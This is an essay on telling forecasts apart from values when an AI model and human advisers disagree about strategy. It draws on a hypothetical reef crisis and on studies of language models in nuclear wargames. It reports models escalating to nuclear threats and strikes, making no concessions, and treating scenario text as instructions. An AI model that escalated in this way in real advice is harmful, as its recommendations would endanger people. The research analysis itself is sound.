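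Readers can also mistake a preference for a forecast. In the forum post *To analysis.sesse.net owner*, a user who had thought Stockfish's contempt setting meant a dislike of draws found that it now added 0.21 pawns by default to the evaluation for the side to move. The displayed evaluations swung like a "rollercoaster", though nothing in the position justified it. Stockfish had dropped the setting by mid-2021. In *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, syzygy (2021) suggested that an adjustable replacement would need information about the opponent's relative strength, which is a matter of fact rather than preference.

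### Credibility, influence and delay

Governments have no rulebook that assigns points to outcomes. Suppose a rival state occupies a disputed reef, and the government asks an AI model and its national-security advisers what to do. The model recommends sending warships to force the rival out, because giving way would damage the government's credibility. Most of the advisers recommend talks, which would gain time and preserve the government's influence with its neighbours.

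Credibility, time and influence are intermediate goals, which people want partly for their expected effects and partly for their own sake. Suppose a government counts sending the ships as a loss of 10 units and a later war as a loss of 80. If one adviser thinks credibility would cut the chance of that war from 30% to 10%, its expected benefit is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which justifies sending the ships. If a second adviser thinks it would cut the chance only to 20%, the benefit is 8, and sending the ships makes sense to her only if she thinks standing firm is worth at least 2 more in itself, perhaps as a matter of honour. Both advisers would write "we must protect our credibility" in a memo, even though the second supports sending the ships partly because she values standing firm for its own sake.

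Evidence about how rivals respond to weakness could help decide between 8 and 16, but it couldn't show what honour is worth. To separate the two questions, the government can ask the model whether it would still send the ships if nobody would ever learn that the government had given way. It can ask the advisers whether five years of talks would be worth having if the reef were certain to be lost at the end.

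*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives examples of such reasoning. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. In one game, Claude argued that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure worked, and it launched a nuclear campaign. This is an odd argument about effects, because the game had only two states. But Payne's character profiles listed credibility among one leader's main concerns, and prestige and personal legacy among the other's. The models may have valued these things in themselves, as part of the roles they were given.

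His results also suggest that credibility can have opposite effects. Other players rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" more often than any other player's. In games without a deadline, they believed it would show restraint and took advantage of that.

### Forecasts that depend on one's own plans

The chance that the rival leaves the reef depends on what the rival thinks the government wants, whereas a patient's chance of surviving an operation doesn't depend on how much she thinks the surgeon wants her to live. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rival would withdraw if the government were prepared to fight, and a 20% chance if the ships would turn back when challenged. The model forecasts 70% because it assumes that the government will fight. The advisers forecast 20% because they know that their president won't.

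The two forecasts sound like a disagreement in belief about the rival, but both can be right because they assume different plans. Each plan reflects how much its maker values the reef. The hospital could give its model and its surgeons the same survival rate and see whether they still disagreed. Nobody can run that test on the forecasts until the government says what it will do if the ships fail. Better intelligence would improve the estimate for each plan, but the government has to choose the plan.

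The rival's choices can also depend on how well the government is doing. In one of Payne's games, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of a possible 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following it up, and Claude judged that its rival's resolve might be weakening. But Claude's lead meant that GPT-5.2 was facing defeat and had little to lose by escalating. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike, one aimed at the enemy's homeland, and won.

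### Risk and time

Moves A and B differ mainly in risk. People who compare strategies seldom say how much risk they would accept, and when they do, they use words that could mean almost any amount. Payne's profiles described one leader's tolerance for risk as "moderate" and the other's as "high". A leader with a "high" tolerance might accept a 5% chance of nuclear war, or a 50% chance.

Attitudes to time can matter just as much. Suppose the rival will turn the reef into a naval base that does 100 units of damage in twenty years, and stopping this now costs 60. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to send the ships. One who discounts the future by 1% a year values the damage at 100/1.01²⁰, or about 82, and sends them. One who discounts it by 5% a year values the damage at about 38, and doesn't.

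More information doesn't remove differences of this kind, though it sometimes makes them irrelevant. If the ships turned out to cost only 20, both people would send them. Asking for the numbers also helps, because an adviser who has to write down a discount rate may find that he doesn't believe in it.

### The path not taken

NextChessMove plays every new version of Stockfish 20,000 times against an older one. A developer who thinks a certain contempt setting wins more games can test it. The government can send its ships or hold talks, but it can't do both and compare the results. If it sends the ships and the rival withdraws, the model's supporters will say the ships worked, and the advisers can say talks would have worked too.

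Past crises provide limited evidence for settling these disagreements. Suppose the model estimates that a policy carries a 5% risk of war in each crisis, and the advisers estimate 10%. A crisis that ends peacefully is almost as likely under the advisers' estimate as under the model's. Twenty peaceful crises in a row would have about a 36% chance if the model is right and a 12% chance if the advisers are, so even that record would not be very surprising under either estimate. Payne raises a similar doubt about the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but the norm may never have faced enough pressure to break it.

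The size of the risk is a question of fact that enough evidence would settle, but nobody will get that evidence in time. A dispute like this can last as long as a dispute about values, so the government shouldn't conclude that the model has different goals just because the dispute persists.

### Language models in wargames

In the first well-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested tended to escalate simulated conflicts and build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the crises lasted 14 simulated days, that the models had 27 possible actions, and that the escalation followed no predictable pattern.

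In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in an imaginary crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an American carrier group. They first chose rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled defence system. Then the system killed Chinese fishermen, and the teams had to plan a response.

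OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the experts to let the defence system pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. All three models also chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon and, after the deaths, to increase weapons production.

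Lamparth and colleagues say that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but they admit that their classification of actions is subjective. In the second half of the game, they classify gathering foreign intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo as aggressive. "Aggressive" is a thick concept, and a diplomat might well object to applying it to these actions.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) used a larger set of questions than earlier work, putting 400 scenarios to seven models. The models differed most over escalation and intervention, and often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) again compared models directly with people. It gave models the briefings and options that human participants had received in simulated crises in the Arctic, Taiwan and the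 Middle East, and collected a justification for every move.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of versions of 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The models answered each version five times. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, they threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

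In Payne's simulation, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%, which is close to the average rate for each player. No model made even a minor concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender.

Neither Payne nor Jensen's group had human players, so their results can't show that models escalate more than experts would. Jensen's group explains that experts may disagree starkly about such scenarios, so a human comparison would have needed answers from a wide range of people.

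### Other forecasts, other values or another game?

League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers and, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, answered the title's question with "We Don't Know". An AI might escalate because it expects restraint to fail, because it cares less about the harm, or because it understood the exercise differently from a human player.

Lamparth's results are weak evidence of what the models themselves valued, because the models' instructions were to imitate a team of humans as accurately as possible. When a model departed from the experts, it had predicted them badly, much as GPT-4o did when Posner and Saran asked it how judges would rule. The models were also poor at connecting attitudes with choices. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated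 teams did.

We can examine forecasts more closely in Payne's records, because each model had to predict its opponent's next action before choosing its own. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, so some of its own restraint may have been a sensible response to a false belief. But Payne also describes turns on which it predicted aggression and held back anyway, and in one game it gave its aim as recovering territory while avoiding actual nuclear use. Its restraint on those turns is more likely to reflect a value. Payne suspects the value came from training on human ratings, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

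GPT-5.2's typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900 when games had a deadline. Payne concludes that time pressure overcame the model's trained restraint, but the model could escalate this way without any change in its values. Suppose it assigns a loss of 50 to defeat and a loss of 30 to a nuclear strike that would prevent defeat. As long as it estimates an even chance of recovering without a strike, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it waits. On the last turn it has no such chance, so the expected loss from waiting is 50 and it strikes. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

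The differences between states in Jensen's study raise similar doubts. A model might threaten nuclear war more readily for North Korea because it thinks a weaker state has fewer other ways to deter an attack. It might also be predicting what North Korea would do, or deferring to that country's own policy. When Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasons, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers don't call the differences between states a bias, because some may be good strategy.

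There is considerable evidence that models' choices depend on how they interpret the exercise. Payne assumed that the leaders would aim at the security of their states, but he didn't state this in the simulation. The rules gave territory to whichever side acted more forcefully, so they often rewarded escalation. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". A human officer might have read this as background, but Claude treated it as an instruction and concluded that it had to press its advantage at once.

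*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents the decision to launch a nuclear strike as a move in a board game, because several models refuse to answer when asked about it directly. Only one side has nuclear weapons, the other can't retaliate, and launching always wins, so a model that launches may just be playing well. Yet Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended the strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. Changing the language doesn't change the rules or the payoffs, so a false belief about the game is an unlikely explanation. It may change the model's attitude, or whether the model treats the launch as a game at all.

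In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as humans do. But Lamparth's experts also knew that no sailors would die. They may still have played as they would in a real crisis, out of professional habit, and nobody has shown that models do the same. Payne's simulation produced unintended escalations at random to imitate accidents. These occurred in 86% of the games, and Jacobs mistakenly describes them as choices by the models. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened because an accident made GPT-5.2's chosen action more extreme.

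Often a model makes no consistent choice to explain. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek's model, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones, which matters when asking what the model values.

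When a model consistently makes the same choice, researchers could present the same crisis as a game, as a historical exercise and as advice to a real ministry, and ask for the same forecasts each time. If the choice changes but the forecasts don't, the model's interpretation of the task probably affects its choice. If neither changes, researchers can vary the stated harm of a clash to learn how much weight the model gives that harm.

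### Breaking a strategic judgment into parts

None of this means that the government has to accept or reject the model's advice about the reef as a whole. Let keeping the reef be worth 1, giving it up quietly be worth 0, and an armed clash cost $k$. If the ships make the rival withdraw with probability $w$, and otherwise lead to a clash, sending them is better when

$$k < \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The ships are worth sending if $k$ is below about 2.3 on the model's estimate of 70%, or below 0.25 on the advisers' estimate of 20%. Suppose both sides instead forecast for the same plan, in which the government will fight, and their estimates become 60% and 50%. The limits on $k$ are then 1.5 and 1. Anyone who thinks a clash would be three times as bad as losing the reef should oppose sending the ships on either estimate, and anyone who thinks it would be half as bad should support it. The remaining factual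 dispute matters only to people whose $k$ lies between 1 and 1.5.

Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the government follows a given plan, can therefore narrow a dispute without ending it. Scoring smaller forecasts could narrow it further. The government could ask both sides whether the rival will send more boats this month, or how it will answer a protest, and give more weight to the side that predicts better.

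Payne's tournament offers some evidence on whether scored forecasts work well. His scale runs from negative values, for concessions, to 1,000. The table excludes games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in forecasting the opponent's action | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

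Claude was the best forecaster on average and won every game without a deadline. But averages give most weight to ordinary turns, and its errors on a few late turns were very damaging. Gemini had the same problem on the last turn of one game, when it cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. The government could make a similar mistake if it trusted the model about war because the model had been right about patrol boats. The link between forecasting and winning is also uncertain because there were so few games.

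Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that only the forecast for the chosen plan can be scored. If the government sends the ships, nobody learns whether the advisers were right about talks. Records of other crises can help, but governments may send ships mainly when they expect the rival to give way, so those records could make ships look more effective than they are. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even the best questions that would be settled by 2030 were expected to resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

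Forced choices can hide conditional plans. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with a "None of the above" option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. A benchmark that allows only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" could record opposite answers from two models with the same conditional plan, if only one of them expected the other state to meet the conditions.

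The government can also state its trade-offs, but ranking its priorities may not be enough. Lamparth's players received three priorities in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers added this list to the models' briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to insist on holding fire until fired upon. Taken literally, a strict ranking means that any reduction in the danger to American sailors, however small, justifies any increase in the risk of war, which few presidents would intend. An exchange rate, such as how much extra danger to the sailors the president would accept to avoid a 1% chance of war, would leave less room for this reading.

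Asking a model for its forecasts and trade-offs may also change its recommendation. When the models Lamparth tested had to simulate a discussion before choosing, they chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, than when they answered directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. The government should therefore ask one copy of the model for only a recommendation, and another for forecasts and trade-offs before its recommendation. If the two recommendations differ, the forecasts and trade-offs explain only the second.
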